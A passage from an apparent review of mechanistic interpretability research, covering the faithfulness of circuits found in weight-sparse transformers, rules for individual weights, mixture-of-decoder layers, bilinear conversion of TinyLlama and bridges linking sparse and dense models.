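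Some units functioned differently when the rest of the model was removed. One unit in a circuit for question marks distinguished questions from statements when the circuit ran on its own, but in the full model the unit's activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them.

Finally, circuits failed on inputs slightly different from those used to find them. One task used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can then succeed by choosing the pronoun whose gender is opposite to that of the second name, and many of the 77 successful searches found this shortcut. The shortcut always fails when both people have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81% of these sentences. Searches that differed only in their random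 starting point also produced circuits that behaved very differently on them.

These results are strong evidence against trusting a circuit because it is small, readable and accurate on its own task, but weaker evidence against the circuits that Gao's team found. Drori set removed units to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 units. He also used smaller models and different tasks. Gao's team had checked their circuits by hand, used one to predict mistakes in the full model, and acknowledged that replacing units with their averages is an imperfect test. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed and that his results provide little evidence about whether training sparse models is worthwhile.

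In the comments on the post, one reader was surprised that zeros had produced smaller circuits, because they had generally seen the opposite, but found the evidence that units changed roles very clear. Another reported the same problem with circuits made from parameter decomposition and recommended testing circuits with random or adversarial removals, as VPD does. Drori suggested adopting a better measure of faithfulness, finding circuits that satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. If they don't, the 16-fold difference may partly reflect how easily the search can find shortcuts in a sparse model.

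### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, interpret individual weights without searching for circuits. They remove a single weight from the full model, record where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short rule that describes those places. For example, one weight in Gao's model affects the predictions when the current word is "import" or "from".

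To test a rule, they keep the weight only where the rule applies. This must undo at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by removing the weight everywhere. They also keep the weight only where the rule does not apply, which must undo at most 25% of the increase. The rule may cover no more than half of the text, and it must pass reliably on new text.

| Model | Share of sampled nonzero MLP weights with a reliable rule |
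|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The choice of language model changed the percentages considerably but not their order. Part of the gap might arise because weights in sparse models tend to have larger effects, which are easier to measure. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

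One neuron in Gao's model responds to numbers. Its nine input weights have separate rules, including ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. The label "detects numbers" is correct, but the individual weights are needed to explain how the neuron produces this response.

Even in the best case, though, 85% of the nonzero weights lack a reliable rule. Some may follow rules that the method can't express, since it only looks at nearby tokens and can't describe meaning or anything that depends on a long passage. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not its effect. Even if two weights into the same neuron each have a clear rule, we can't tell from the rules whether their effects add or form an AND.

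### Mixtures of simpler layers

A third kind of design divides a layer into many simple parts and uses only a few at a time. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), Oldfield and colleagues replace a trained MLP with a mixture of decoders, which can contain tens of thousands of linear sublayers. For each token, a gate selects a few sublayers, and the output is

Σ_n a_n W_n z

where z is a hidden vector computed from the input, W_n is the matrix of sublayer n, and a_n is zero for most n. Storing so many separate matrices would be impractical, so the sublayers share one matrix and each rescales its outputs differently.

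A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation. A sublayer can write different vectors depending on z, so fewer active units may be enough to reproduce the MLP. Oldfield and colleagues report a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieve, in language models with up to 3 billion parameters. But because a sublayer's output is more flexible, naming the sublayer explains less of what it does. The mixture also learns to imitate the MLP's output, so like a transcoder, it may compute that output by a different mechanism than the MLP does.

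### What this says about ordinary models

We could understand bilinear and weight-sparse models very well and still learn nothing about the models people actually use. Softmax Linear Units, the earlier attempt to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the activation function, invited the same objection. The papers on the newer models respond to it in different ways.

Pearce and Dooms's team hope that developers will adopt bilinear layers, because they reduce performance only slightly. The team also tried converting an existing SwiGLU model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. SwiGLU applies z × sigmoid(βz) to its gate, usually with β = 1. When β is 0, the sigmoid is always 1/2, so the layer is bilinear. The team gradually lowered β over 120 million tokens of text, then trained the model on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained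 on the same text without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

This makes conversion look practical, but the experiment measured only the loss. It did not test whether the converted model computes its answers in the same way as the original, so an explanation of one might not apply to the other. The mathematics can also help without conversion. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies it to language model activations, using squared and multiplied directions to find curved structures that ordinary linear features would split up. This improves the description of what a model represents, but it doesn't show how its MLPs compute it.

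Gao's team don't expect anyone to train the most capable models with sparse weights. In the post on types of sparsity, its author, a team member, calls the need for special training a "downside" that the team accepts because it gives clean circuits. They propose building a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that dense models might share. The mistake on long lists is one such pattern, but it is only suggestive, because two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

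Their more direct answer is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, small networks called bridges translate between the two models' activations. Training rewards the pair for still working when part of the computation runs in one model and the rest in the other. They then change a unit in the sparse model, translate the change, and apply it to the dense model. In a four-layer dense model, changing the sparse unit for the type of quotation mark made the model much more likely to close a double quotation mark with a single one. A similar change to a unit that helps predict a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

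Both results are consistent with the two models representing the same information, but the tests cover only one unit at a time in one small model. They don't test whether the dense model combines its features by the same rule as the sparse one. To test this, researchers could change two sparse units separately and together, translate each change to the dense model, and compare the non-additive part of the effect in both models.
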